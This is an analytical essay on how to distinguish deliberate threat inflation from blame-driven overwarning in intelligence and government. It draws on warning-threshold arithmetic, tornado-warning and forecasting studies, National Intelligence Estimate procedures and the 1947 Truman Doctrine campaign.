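# Threat inflation and blame-driven overwarning: how to tell them apart

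## How does inflating a threat differ from warning too much out of fear of blame?

Governments depend on warnings about dangers most people cannot check, such as a rival's weapons or a coming attack. Warnings can overstate these dangers for different reasons. Threat inflation is presenting a danger as greater or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports, in order to gain money, votes or a policy. Blame-driven overwarning is warning too often or too strongly because the warner would be blamed more for a missed disaster than for a false alarm.

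Threat inflation and overwarning out of fear of blame can produce the same warning, so historians still argue over past episodes. Examples include the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and the 1976 Team B exercise, in which outside experts challenged the CIA's view of Soviet strength. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) recounts how the phrase "threat inflation" came into popular use later, with the war on terrorism and the Bush administration's campaign for invading Iraq. Critics now bring a similar charge against AI companies that warn about their own technology. The practice is far older than the phrase. The political-theory paper *Democratic Alarmism* quotes Aristotle's advice that rulers should "invent terrors, and bring distant dangers near".

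### What counts as inflating a threat

Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Their definition is the usual starting point, though they admit that many scholars, including several contributors to their own book, find it imperfect.

The word "disinterested" is hard to apply, because calling a threat inflated requires a sober estimate to compare with the warning, and often nobody has one. Few people outside government can see a foreign missile site, and most of those who can see one work for an agency with a stake in the answer. Realists, the school of international relations that explains what states do by power and uncertainty, add that several readings of a threat are usually plausible at the time and only hindsight shows which was too pessimistic. They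 argue that even with inspectors in Iraq, a leader could not have known for sure that no weapons were hidden there. On this view, most charges of inflation are disagreements about how much weight to give a worst-case estimate, which describes the most dangerous plausible state of affairs rather than the most likely one.

The objection is a good one, but the definition still holds, because it compares a claim with the evidence available at the time, not with how things turned out. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at one in ten has not inflated the threat if no attack comes, but a politician who reads that analysis and calls the attack certain has inflated it, even if the attack comes. The comparison does not need a single correct number either. A speaker who removes every qualification from a report has gone beyond the evidence on any plausible reading of it. But the realists are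 right that an outsider often cannot tell whether a threat has been inflated when the evidence is thin and the experts disagree widely.

Definitions also differ on whether threat inflation requires dishonesty. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and adds that it "need not involve lying". For example, a person might warn someone on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of helicopter skiers killed in the Canadian Rockies. The warning may be entirely true, but it omits that an avalanche in New Hampshire is very unlikely. Friedman argues that US leaders often exaggerate this way, by dwelling on a dangerous possibility and omitting its probability. Leaders can also exaggerate how bad a threat is or how near. *Democratic Alarmism* describes a leader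 who tells the public that a virus kills 5% of those infected while believing the figure is closer to 1%.

Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, defines threat inflation more strictly, as knowingly exaggerating the size of a threat in order to persuade. If a politician truly believes the danger is massive and appeals to fear to get people to act, Rosenberg calls it threat emphasis. The two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions, as an early Cold War case shows. In 1947 President Truman wanted money to help Greece and Turkey hold off communist movements, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly told the White House to "scare the hell out of the American people". Dean Acheson, who became Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that convincing the public of the danger sometimes took rhetoric that was "clearer than truth". He may have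 been admitting to inflation, or he may have believed in the whole of the danger and merely simplified it for a war-weary public. The right label depends on how much he thought he was exaggerating.

The choice of definition determines what one must prove. Benjamin Friedman's requires only comparing the speech with the evidence, while Rosenberg's requires showing what the speaker privately believed. A workable middle course is to compare the warning with disinterested analysis and also ask about its purpose. On this definition, a warner inflates a threat by going beyond the evidence to gain money, votes or a policy, whether through a false statement or a true but misleading one. This includes leaders whose purpose is unselfish. The realist John Mearsheimer, whose view *Democratic Alarmism* examines, holds that leaders exaggerate when they see a real danger that the public cannot otherwise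 appreciate, and that they deceive the public for its own good.

### Misses, false alarms and blame

A warning system can fail by missing a real threat or by raising a false alarm about one that does not materialize. No system with imperfect information can eliminate both errors. Warning on weaker evidence catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a mathematical analysis that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes designing a warning system as a trade-off between the two errors. It also counts an alert that arrives too late to act on as a failure to warn.

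According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, analysts who are too cautious are blamed for failing to warn, and those who are too aggressive are accused of "crying wolf". Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point to a decade in which US intelligence agencies faced both criticisms, first for not predicting the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist.

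Blame-driven overwarning can arise when warners are punished more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. If a miss ends careers and a false alarm leads only to an awkward hearing, a warner has reason to lower the warning threshold (the probability of a threat above which they issue a warning) or to word each warning more strongly than the evidence supports.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues that caution does not require a biased estimate, though people often excuse overestimates as caution. Someone who wants to be safe can take an honest estimate of, say, 10% and still choose the safe course, so an expert who reports 40% instead adds no safety that the honest estimate didn't already allow. The paper suggests that such experts are more plausibly protecting themselves, since they are punished more harshly for an unexpected failure than for an undue overestimate.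 But the penalty for overestimating is not always lighter. Rosenberg recalls the 2012 presidential debate in which Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States. Romney was punished for overstating one danger, though largely because he seemed to be understating another, terrorism.

### Four directors and one sentence

In an invented case, the director of an intelligence agency has to report on a rival state's long-range missiles. Satellite photographs show a factory and some launch sites. A careful outsider with good photographs of the whole country would estimate that the rival will most likely have about 50 missiles in three years, with perhaps a one in ten chance of having 200. The director writes, "The rival could have 200 missiles within three years." Four different people in the job could each sign exactly that sentence.

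One of them wants a budget for a new fleet of satellites. She thinks 50 missiles is the likely figure, but she knows that the legislature will not buy the satellites to watch 50 missiles, so she reports the 200 and leaves out the odds.

Another also expects about 50 but writes 200 because he fears blame. If he wrote 50 and 200 turned up, a commission of inquiry would publicly examine his report, but everybody will be relieved if his estimate proves too high. He isn't after money, and he would sign the same sentence even if the legislature had frozen his budget for ten years.

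A director may also simply be mistaken. Her only clear photographs cover the province where the rival has put most of its sites, and she assumes the rest of the country looks the same. She believes the figure of 200, has no stake in it, and would drop it if she saw better photographs. Honest errors like this can come from missing facts, but also from what psychologists call unmotivated biases, which are ordinary shortcuts in reasoning. A common one is to treat a rival's arms purchases as proof of a hostile character while explaining one's own as a response to circumstances.

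Such errors seem to be widespread. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, despite strong incentives to be accurate. A false positive in such a study need not be an exaggerated threat, so the result does not explain any particular warning. But it does mean that an exaggerated warning could plausibly be an honest error, even when the person giving it had a motive to be dishonest.

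The last director holds a motivated belief, a sincere belief shaped by what is convenient for the believer or the organization. His agency developed around counting missiles, and his colleagues' careers depend on there being missiles to count. Nobody lies, but the agency rechecks photographs that suggest 50 missiles and puts those that suggest 200 straight into the report. After some years of this, he sincerely believes there are 200. Thrall and Cramer explain that motivated biases allow leaders who look self-serving to sincerely believe that they are not. *Democratic Alarmism* would class unconscious self-seeking with deliberate manipulation. That may be fair as a moral judgment, but it is less useful for predicting how the director will respond to contrary evidence.

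| Director | What the director believes | What the report says | What the director gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a budget | About 50 likely, 200 a remote chance | "Could have 200" | Money for the agency |
| Fears blame | About 50 likely, 200 a remote chance | "Could have 200" | Cover if 200 turn up |
| Is mistaken | 200 likely, on poor information | "Could have 200" | Nothing |
| Holds a convenient belief | 200 likely, after years of one-sided checking | "Could have 200" | Money and standing for the agency, without scheming for them |

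Benjamin Friedman's definition covers all four, since each gives an exaggerated sense of danger. Rosenberg's covers the director who wants a budget but not the two who believe the figure. It is harder to apply to the director who fears blame, because he exaggerates knowingly but mainly to protect himself. If one of the two believers goes on television to press for action, that is threat emphasis, as it would be if someone with the correct figure made the same broadcast. Real officials can fit more than one of these descriptions at once.

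### What a National Intelligence Estimate records

Readers cannot distinguish the four directors by the sentence alone. A record of who else saw the evidence, and who disagreed, might help. The main record of that kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question. Walter Bedell Smith introduced NIEs in 1950, when he took over the CIA.

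The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts, now produces these papers. It first sets the questions and assigns the drafting. Agency representatives then review the draft line by line and give each key judgment a level of confidence, and the heads of the agencies review and approve the result, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The conclusions are the official position of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. Jay Clayton has held that office since August 2026, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page. At the time of the missile gap, Team B and the Iraq estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, was responsible for the estimates. Under Smith's rules, the other intelligence chiefs could argue with the director but not outvote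 him, and he could not make them agree.

According to a declassified CIA paper, any agency had the right to dissent explicitly from any or all parts of an intelligence estimate. These dissents have often appeared as footnotes. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title also provides for estimates to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". Later readers can therefore check whether the agency with a weapons program at stake also gave the highest figure.

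The Congressional Research Service warns that the bureaucratic process can pull conclusions towards agencies' own perspectives, for instance when a judgment about a threat greatly affects the size and shape of US forces. It also cites a complaint from John McLaughlin, a deputy director who had run the process, that negotiation waters judgments down.

Agencies also have to take part. Officials told Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council in 2025 and has resumed co-authoring some in recent months. The Jerusalem Post's longer version of the story, *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*, includes the CIA's reply that it "participates fully". It also cites current and former officials who say some analysts now avoid contradicting the White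 House for fear of retaliation. If so, an estimate without footnotes may reflect caution as much as agreement.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Each of the four directors needs a different remedy. Better photographs would correct the mistaken director, and training might help too, since Jeffrey Friedman thinks the flaws he measured can be fixed. Photographs would do little about the director who wants a budget, because she already knows that 50 is the likelier figure. Somebody else needs the means and a reason to contradict her. Benjamin Friedman hopes to bring groups that lose from exaggeration into the debate, such as business interests that want lower taxes.

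Neither remedy works on the director who fears blame. His superiors would have to change what they punish, perhaps by judging him on how accurate his stated probabilities are over many reports instead of on the one disaster he missed. Tetlock and Mellers caution that accountability is "no panacea" and that its effects on judgment depend on the type of accountability.

The director with the convenient belief may be the hardest to help. Under oath he will say what he sincerely believes, and he will interpret new photographs to fit that belief. Competitive analysis, giving two teams the same evidence and comparing their conclusions, could expose his bias, provided the second team doesn't have a convenient belief of its own.

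Scholars also have a stake in how exaggerated threats are explained. Benjamin Friedman suspects that his colleagues blame misperception too often, partly because it flatters them by giving them the role of correcting leaders' mistakes, and partly because the remedies threaten no important organization. Realists would reply that he is too quick to see dishonesty where there was only uncertainty.

Confusing the two does harm in either direction. If a director who was mistaken is punished as a liar, her successors will learn to keep quiet, which makes missed threats more likely. A director who exaggerated a threat to get a budget for satellites will get them if she is treated as merely short of information.

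## Why would a warner who fears blame overstate danger?

A person who fears blame for a missed disaster has a reason to announce threats that he thinks are unlikely. A short calculation gives the lowest probability at which he will warn, based on what he expects to suffer for a missed disaster and for a false alarm.

### The warning threshold

Suppose an analyst judges that a threat has probability p of being real, and that correct calls cost her nothing. If she warns and nothing happens, the false alarm costs her F. The chance of that is 1 − p, so her expected cost from warning is (1 − p) × F. If she stays silent and the threat is real, the miss costs her M, so her expected cost from silence is p × M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

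p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is her warning threshold. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so an agency that doubles both doesn't change the threshold. If the penalties are equal, the threshold is 50%, and it falls as the penalty for a miss grows relative to the penalty for a false alarm.

A low threshold for warning can be sensible. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated one for the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable. They valued the villagers' run up the hill at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the sheep at risk at $600 (three at $200 each). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false even if he does his job properly. The formula above gives the same threshold, since a false alarm wastes $60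 and a miss costs $540 (the villagers lose $600 worth of sheep but avoid the $60 run).

Suppose an intelligence analyst serves a society that, like the village, loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a miss. A warning benefits this society only if the threat is more than 10% likely. But the analyst weighs her own losses. A false alarm means an awkward meeting, which she counts as 1, and a miss could end her career, which she counts as 49. Her own threshold is therefore 1/50, or 2%. She will announce a threat that she judges 5% likely, though society would be better off if she kept quiet.

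| | False alarm | Miss | Threshold | Expected cost of warning at 5% | Expected cost of silence at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Analyst | 1 | 49 | 2% | 0.95 | 2.45 |

Of a hundred such threats, about five will be real. Warning about all of them does society 95 units of harm through false alarms, compared with the 45 that missed threats would have done if the warner had stayed silent.

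The analyst overwarns because her threshold is 2% while society's is 10%. If a missed attack did society 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, 2% would be the right threshold, and for some catastrophes the ratio may be even higher. So anyone who accuses a warner of excessive caution needs some idea of how much a miss would have harmed everyone else.

### Honest warnings about unlikely threats

An analyst who decides to warn of any danger she thinks is at least 2% likely can still report its probability honestly. She can write that she puts the chance at 5% and thinks her readers should know, and a reader who weighs the consequences differently can ignore her. If she writes 30% instead to make sure somebody acts, she has falsified her estimate.

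One defense of the falsified number, which Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defense, is that underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating one that it is reasonable to inflate the probability if nothing else will produce the right policy. Their companion article, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), suggests a division of labor that would remove this excuse. Agencies would score analysts' probabilities by a rule that penalizes estimates equally for being too high or too low, and elected officials would decide how much each kind of error matters. An official who could not tolerate even a 1% chance of a miss, a position that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, could argue in public for acting at 1% but could not press the analysts to raise their estimate. By the formula, acting at 1% means treating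 a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Overwarning is hard to tell apart from overstating danger in practice, because warnings seldom include numbers. If the public assumes that an agency warns when the probability reaches 10%, but it really warns at 2%, people will overestimate the danger without having been told anything untrue. Words for probability are just as easy to misunderstand. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, describe a 1951 National Intelligence Estimate that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, widely regarded as the founder of modern intelligence analysis, later asked his colleagues on the estimates board what they took the phrase to mean, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. An analyst who fears blame can therefore call a 20% threat a "serious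 possibility" and let readers take it to mean 80%.

Some warners also announce unlikely threats because that is their job. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) includes a mindset "focused on possibilities over probabilities" among the principles of warning. He contrasts it with ordinary analysis, which looks for the most likely outcome. An officer trained in this tradition may warn of a threat she considers 5% likely without thinking of her career, so a run of low-probability warnings is weak evidence that a warner fears blame.

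### Which mistakes bring blame

The example assumed that an analyst suffers far more for a miss than for a false alarm. Jack Davis, who wrote for the CIA's center for the study of analysis, described a more balanced dilemma in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002). He wrote that analysts must warn early enough for officials to act and convincingly enough to make them want to. Waiting for hard evidence usually makes the warning late, but warning without it can make the analyst unconvincing. Critics can blame analysts either way. Davis thought the charge of crying wolf had some substance, because officials who guard against a threat that never materializes may neglect one that does.

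But four of the five critical studies of the 1990s that Davis summarized dealt with threats that analysts had missed or had allegedly spotted late, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and India's nuclear tests in 1998. None of the five, as he describes them, responded to a false alarm. One, by Donald Rumsfeld's commission on the ballistic missile threat, called on analysts to spell out the implications of alarming possibilities until they could rule them out. Davis adds that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings. An analyst who read this record would have concluded that missing a threat leads to a commission of inquiry.

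But blame can change direction. US intelligence agencies were blamed for missing a threat before September 11, and then for overstating one in Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" and explain why it doesn't improve anything using signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise.

Unstable foreign regimes usually show more signs of trouble than stable ones, but the two groups overlap, so an analyst who sorts them will make some errors no matter how much pressure she is under. She can only choose which errors to make. Suppose the signs of trouble follow a bell curve in each group, with the averages one standard deviation apart. If she flags every regime above the midpoint between the averages, she will catch 69% of the unstable regimes and wrongly flag 31% of the stable ones. If her superiors punish her for a miss and she lowers her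 threshold by one standard deviation, she will catch 93% and wrongly flag 69%, without getting any better at telling the regimes apart.

Tetlock and Mellers expect agencies to alternate between missed threats and false alarms. When critics attack an agency for a miss, it lowers its threshold for warning. False alarms follow and give the agency a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. They argue that accountability can only alter the mix of errors unless it changes how well analysts process information. This is a persuasive account of the incentives, but it rests on two famous failures and a model. Testing it requires many warnings with known outcomes, which weather services have.

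### Evidence from weather warnings

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined every US tornado warning from 1986 to 2016. They separated forecasters' skill at telling which storms would produce tornadoes from their threshold for issuing a warning. In 2011 forecasters issued advance warnings for 70% of tornadoes. The figure fell to 63% in 2012 and 53% in 2013, and stayed near 50% through 2016. False alarms also fell. Skill hardly changed, so forecasters had most likely begun to require stronger evidence before warning.

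Brooks and Correia connect the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. The timing fits the blame theory in that forecasters responded to criticism within about a year, as Tetlock and Mellers would predict. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not come under the same pressure, showed little or no change in 2012. But the episode contradicts a simple version of the theory, because disasters are usually said to make warners quicker to warn, and this one led to demands for fewer warnings.

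Before the change, about three in four tornado warnings were false alarms. Brooks and Correia's model implies that, from that starting point, cutting the false alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two points. Most of the additional tornadoes missed were weak. The Weather Service also shortened its standard warning from 45 minutes to 30 at about the same time, which accounts for some of the decline. Forecasters may also have accepted that the public wanted fewer false alarms, rather than acted out of fear. The study is good evidence that warning thresholds shifted in response to outside pressure while forecasting skill stayed the same, but weaker evidence about why forecasters responded.

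*The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts* (Joslyn, Pak and colleagues, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment in which ten atmospheric science students forecast winds around Puget Sound from historical data and decided when to post an advisory for small boats. The researchers suspected that forecasters would post advisories even when high winds were unlikely, to be on the safe side. For half the forecasts, the students also saw a chart of the probability of high winds. They tended to post too many advisories when that probability was below 10%, and the chart reduced the excess. Overall, they posted advisories 45% of the time without the chart and 38% with it, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

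The students also posted too few advisories when high winds were 90% to 100% likely, which a threshold lowered out of caution cannot explain. A simpler explanation for both errors is that students without the chart often misjudged the probability. Nobody penalized them for misses, so the experiment provides little evidence about blame. However, Joslyn and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Keith, which found that forecasters predicted bad weather too often when safety was at stake.

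### How Canadian analysts handled the pressure

The best data on intelligence forecasts come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and outside experts later determined what had happened.

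These analysts' average forecast matched the actual frequency of events to within about one percentage point, and 94% of their forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%. If fear of blame had led them to inflate their forecasts, events should have happened less often than they predicted. Their main flaw was underconfidence. Events they gave a probability of 75%, for instance, tended to happen more often than that. The underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those more important to policymakers.

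In an article for Policy Options, Mandel attributes the analysts' underconfidence to pressure to get the big calls right. So fear of blame may well have shaped the forecasts by pulling them towards 50%. An underconfident analyst will understate the danger of a threat that is truly 90% likely and overstate the danger of one that is truly 2% likely. The analysts' caution had limits, though, because they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, where someone who only wanted to play safe would have put most of them.

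The study does not refute the theory, for two reasons. Many of the forecasts had nothing to do with threats, and some predicted that an event would not happen, so the study could have missed a tendency to exaggerate dangers in particular. It also measured probabilities, not the thresholds for issuing a warning, and an agency could hold accurate private estimates and still announce far too many threats with a 5% probability. The Canadian results are therefore evidence against the dishonest form of blame-driven overwarning but not the honest form. The NATO officials in Jeffrey Friedman's research, by contrast, were overconfident and prone to false positives, which suggests that the habits of one unit may not carry over to others.

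Training, like punishment, can push analysts in one direction. Mandel and Tetlock worry that repeatedly warning analysts about overconfidence will mainly make them underconfident, a hypothesis they say agencies should test.

Accountability itself is not necessarily the problem. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament, and found that holding people responsible for outcomes had long-term benefits. Unlike a commission of inquiry, which usually looks at one forecast, a tournament judges people on many.

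### When fear of blame keeps warners quiet

The theory also predicts underwarning when false alarms, relative to misses, are worse for the warner than for society. Suppose the analyst's penalty is 4 for a false alarm and only 1 for a miss. Her threshold rises to 80%, so she will not warn of a threat she judges 30% likely, even though society's threshold is 10%.

Fear of blame can also keep an analyst silent. This can happen just after a famous false alarm, when a warning would set off an expensive response with the analyst's name on it, or when nobody would be blamed for a miss. Tetlock and Mellers describe how people who fear punishment for outcomes beyond their control gather around the consensus, reasoning that their employer can't fire all of them. An analyst who is silent along with everybody else is fairly safe. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait, analysts had repeatedly judged an early war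 unlikely because they assumed Iraq needed years to recover from its war with Iran. According to Davis, so many of them shared this assumption that they rarely examined it. This may have been an honest mistake, but it also put no single analyst at much risk.

Even a warner who cares only about the public may want a higher threshold for warning, because people stop listening after too many false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. One group received 45 recommendations to salt, including 29 false alarms, and another received 56, including 38 false alarms. Only two of the eleven extra recommendations were right. Participants who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less and were less likely to follow the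 advice, though the effect was moderate.

Roulston and Smith modeled the shepherd boy's choice of when to warn. In their simplest model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, responding costs almost nothing, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold for issuing it. If the boy warns whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, only a tenth of the village responds. The best threshold in this model is about 58%, which prevents roughly 38% of the losses, compared with 10% for the lower threshold. Britain's weather service was using a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

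This result depends heavily on the assumed link between the threshold and obedience, and Roulston and Smith say the true relationship is poorly understood. They also found that raising the threshold helps little when the danger is rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, because people then respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give. Surprise attacks are probably closer to that case than to ordinary bad weather.

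Policymakers face different risks than analysts do. In The Cipher Brief, a former US intelligence officer argues that an official who acts on a false warning suffers visible, personal damage to their political capital and relationships, while one who ignores a true warning shares the blame with colleagues, predecessors and the institution. His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. US agencies publicly and correctly predicted it, but governments imposed the most consequential sanctions and greatly increased lethal aid only after the invasion had begun.

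Tetlock and Mellers seem to say the opposite, that few politicians want to admit to anything but zero tolerance for missing, say, a radiological attack on an American city. Taken literally, that would require analysts to warn about everything. The two accounts are compatible because warning is different from acting. A politician loses nothing by demanding that analysts mention every danger, but evacuating a city or sanctioning a trading partner is expensive, and he can be blamed for it. He can want to hear about a danger even when its probability is near zero, but act only when it reaches 80%. Analysts therefore have a reason to warn early and often, even when officials have a reason to wait.

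This arrangement gives analysts a second reason to exaggerate. If an analyst believes that a threat with a 40% probability deserves action, but knows that her superiors act only at 80%, she may be tempted to report 80%. She would be inflating the number to change policy, even if she also feared blame.

### What fear of blame should look like

A warner who fears both kinds of blame does better to be vague than to pick a side. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency facing unpredictable blame will rationally write estimates that are as "qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable" as it can get away with. They give an invented but typical forecast that would let its author claim to have foreseen almost anything: North Korea will quite likely continue as before, but a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp turn towards either confrontation or conciliation.

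Vagueness also produces more warnings. A hedged warning still counts as a warning if disaster strikes, but it is hard to call a false alarm if nothing happens. If hedging cuts the analyst's penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 0.1, while the penalty for a miss stays at 49, her threshold for warning drops from 2% to 0.2%, and she will mention nearly everything. The Canadian analysts were less evasive than this, since they put numbers on most of their forecasts. Even so, about a third of their unconditional forecasts could not be scored, because they lacked a number or because the forecast or its outcome was too ambiguous.

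Fear of blame should also produce warnings about many kinds of danger. The director in the invented missile case who wanted to protect himself had no special interest in missiles, so he would hedge in the same way about a coup, an epidemic or a terrorist attack if an inquiry might later ask why he had said nothing. His warnings should become more frequent after a publicized miss and less frequent after a publicized false alarm. He has no reason to warn about a danger, however serious, if nobody would hold him responsible for missing it.

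## How do budgets and political aims produce exaggerated threats?

An agency whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to exaggerate it. In his Cato Institute chapter, Benjamin Friedman offers an explanation for why the exaggeration survives even though voters, legislators and rival officials could expose it. He combines an economist's theory of who bothers to organize with a political scientist's theory of how people win political fights.

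### Who gains from alarm and who pays for it

Suppose the satellites that the invented agency director wanted cost $1 billion, split equally among 100 million taxpayers at $10 each. The agency gets its fleet, a manufacturer gets the contract, and the town around the factory gets several thousand jobs. If the rival state will have only 50 missiles, the satellites may be a waste of money. But no taxpayer will take a week to study missile sites to save $10, while the manufacturer would spend $1 million lobbying for a $1 billion contract.

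A taxpayer who did study missile sites would mostly benefit other people, because everybody else's bill would fall by $10 too. The economist Mancur Olson analyzed this as a free-rider problem, in which most people leave the work to somebody else because they can enjoy the benefit without contributing. Small groups with a lot at stake can overcome the problem by making their members contribute and rewarding those who do. Benjamin Friedman concludes that policy depends less on a program's total costs and benefits than on how they are distributed. He expects an expensive and aggressive response to a threat when responding brings large gains to a few people and small costs to everyone, and little government action when the costs fall on a few people and everyone benefits slightly.

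The same logic applies to a wasteful bridge, except that taxpayers can count the cars on a bridge but cannot check secret evidence about foreign missiles. Journalists mostly have to rely on officials for this evidence, and officials can cut off a reporter who offends them. Anyone who wanted to check the director's figure of 200 missiles would probably end up asking her agency.

People who gain from alarm can promote it without conspiring. Les Aspin, a congressman who later became secretary of defense, attributed the power of the military-industrial complex to "1,001 individual and basically unrelated decisions" that together have the effect of a conspiracy. Members of Congress often join the defense committees because their state or district has a base or a factory. Contractors themselves say little about foreign threats, since their bias is too obvious, but they pay for studies and place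 subcontracts in many districts. Agencies promote the threats that suit the work they already do. Benjamin Friedman suggests that the US Coast Guard might hesitate to play up terrorism if fighting it meant fewer harbor patrols. He expects officials to be slow to warn of new kinds of threat and to keep warning of old ones after they have passed.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight in front of a crowd, where the losing side has a reason to draw in the spectators. American government divides power among so many committees, agencies and branches that anyone who wants a new policy usually starts out losing. Warning of danger is one way to draw in the public. According to Benjamin Friedman, most such warnings fail, and failure tends to lead to louder ones.

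His theory describes tendencies, and he accepts that officials often put the public's interests ahead of their own. The theory is more useful for explaining why an exaggeration goes uncorrected than for identifying one, because the manufacturer would lobby just as hard for satellites that the country badly needed.

### How Truman's staff sold aid to Greece and Turkey

A leader with no budget at stake may still stress a danger to pass a policy he has already chosen. The records of Truman's request for aid to Greece and Turkey show that the policy came before the argument for it.

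In late February 1947 Britain told the United States that it could no longer support the Greek and Turkish governments. Within days Truman accepted in principle that the United States should take over, and he called in the leaders of Congress. The State Department's *Report on the Meeting of the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee Subcommittee* confirms that, before the subcommittee began work on the public case, the administration told them it favored a loan and arms for Greece. *Memorandum on Genesis of President Truman’s March 12 Speech*, by the department's director of public affairs, Russell (1947), records the agreement with the congressional leaders that the request had to "make clear the nature and gravity of the world situation" to have any chance, because helping a former ally would not be reason enough. Russell then had to work out whether to present the conflict as one between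 the United States and Russia, between capitalism and communism, "or however".

Several people involved thought Truman's speech went too far. George Kennan, a diplomat and Soviet specialist, submitted a draft that dealt mainly with the needs of the Greek people. Clark Clifford, Truman's special counsel, found another State Department draft too mild and strengthened it. According to Plopeanu, Clifford's assistant George Elsey wrote to him on March 7 that the Soviets had recently done nothing overt that could serve as an adequate pretext. Clifford replied that the speech was the opening gun in a campaign to make the public realize the war wasn't over, according to the Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014). Secretary of State George Marshall, who read the final text in Paris on his way to Moscow, also objected that the rhetoric was too strong. He gave way when told that Congress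 would not act without it. The Senate passed the aid bill by 67 votes to 23 and the House by 287 to 107.

These records are good evidence that a political aim shaped the wording, but they do not show that anyone privately thought the danger was small. Marshall, who disliked rhetoric, had told the congressional leaders it was "not alarmist" to say that Greece might be the first of a series of crises that could extend Soviet domination to Europe, the Middle East and Asia. He was asking for votes too, but he chose these words before Clifford's revisions. The disagreement was mostly about scope. Truman turned a crisis in two countries into a policy of supporting "free peoples" who were resisting subjugation, and Kennan thought this invited almost any country with problems to ask for help. Some thirty years later, Clifford conceded that the rhetoric had perhaps been overheated. Most likely, Truman's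 staff believed in the danger and stretched it to cover the whole world because Congress would not pay for Greece alone.

Rosenberg recounts how Republicans then used the larger claim against Truman, asking why he was not doing more to stop communism in China. Truman had warned that funding the Chinese Nationalists would be "pouring money down a rat hole", but in 1948 he approved it to protect his plans for Europe.

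### Lying, selecting and hiring

Officials can say things they do not believe because it serves their interests. General Lucius Clay, the US military governor in Germany, may have done so in a telegram to Washington in March 1948. He reported that Soviet officials' attitude had changed and described a feeling that war might come suddenly. The administration shared the telegram with members of Congress. History News Network's *Did Harry Truman Use Scare Tactics to Get the Marshall Plan Approved?* quotes Clay's later explanation that the Army was having trouble bringing back the draft and "needed a strong message from me" to use in testimony.

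Even this does not prove that Clay made up the feeling. The historian Frank Kofsky argued that the administration fabricated the whole war scare of that spring. The historian Robert Ferrell maintained that Truman was "scared stiff", and cited a letter in which Truman told his wife that war might begin within thirty days. Clay's explanation is strong evidence of why he sent the telegram, but the letter is better evidence of what Truman believed, because he had no political reason to exaggerate to his wife.

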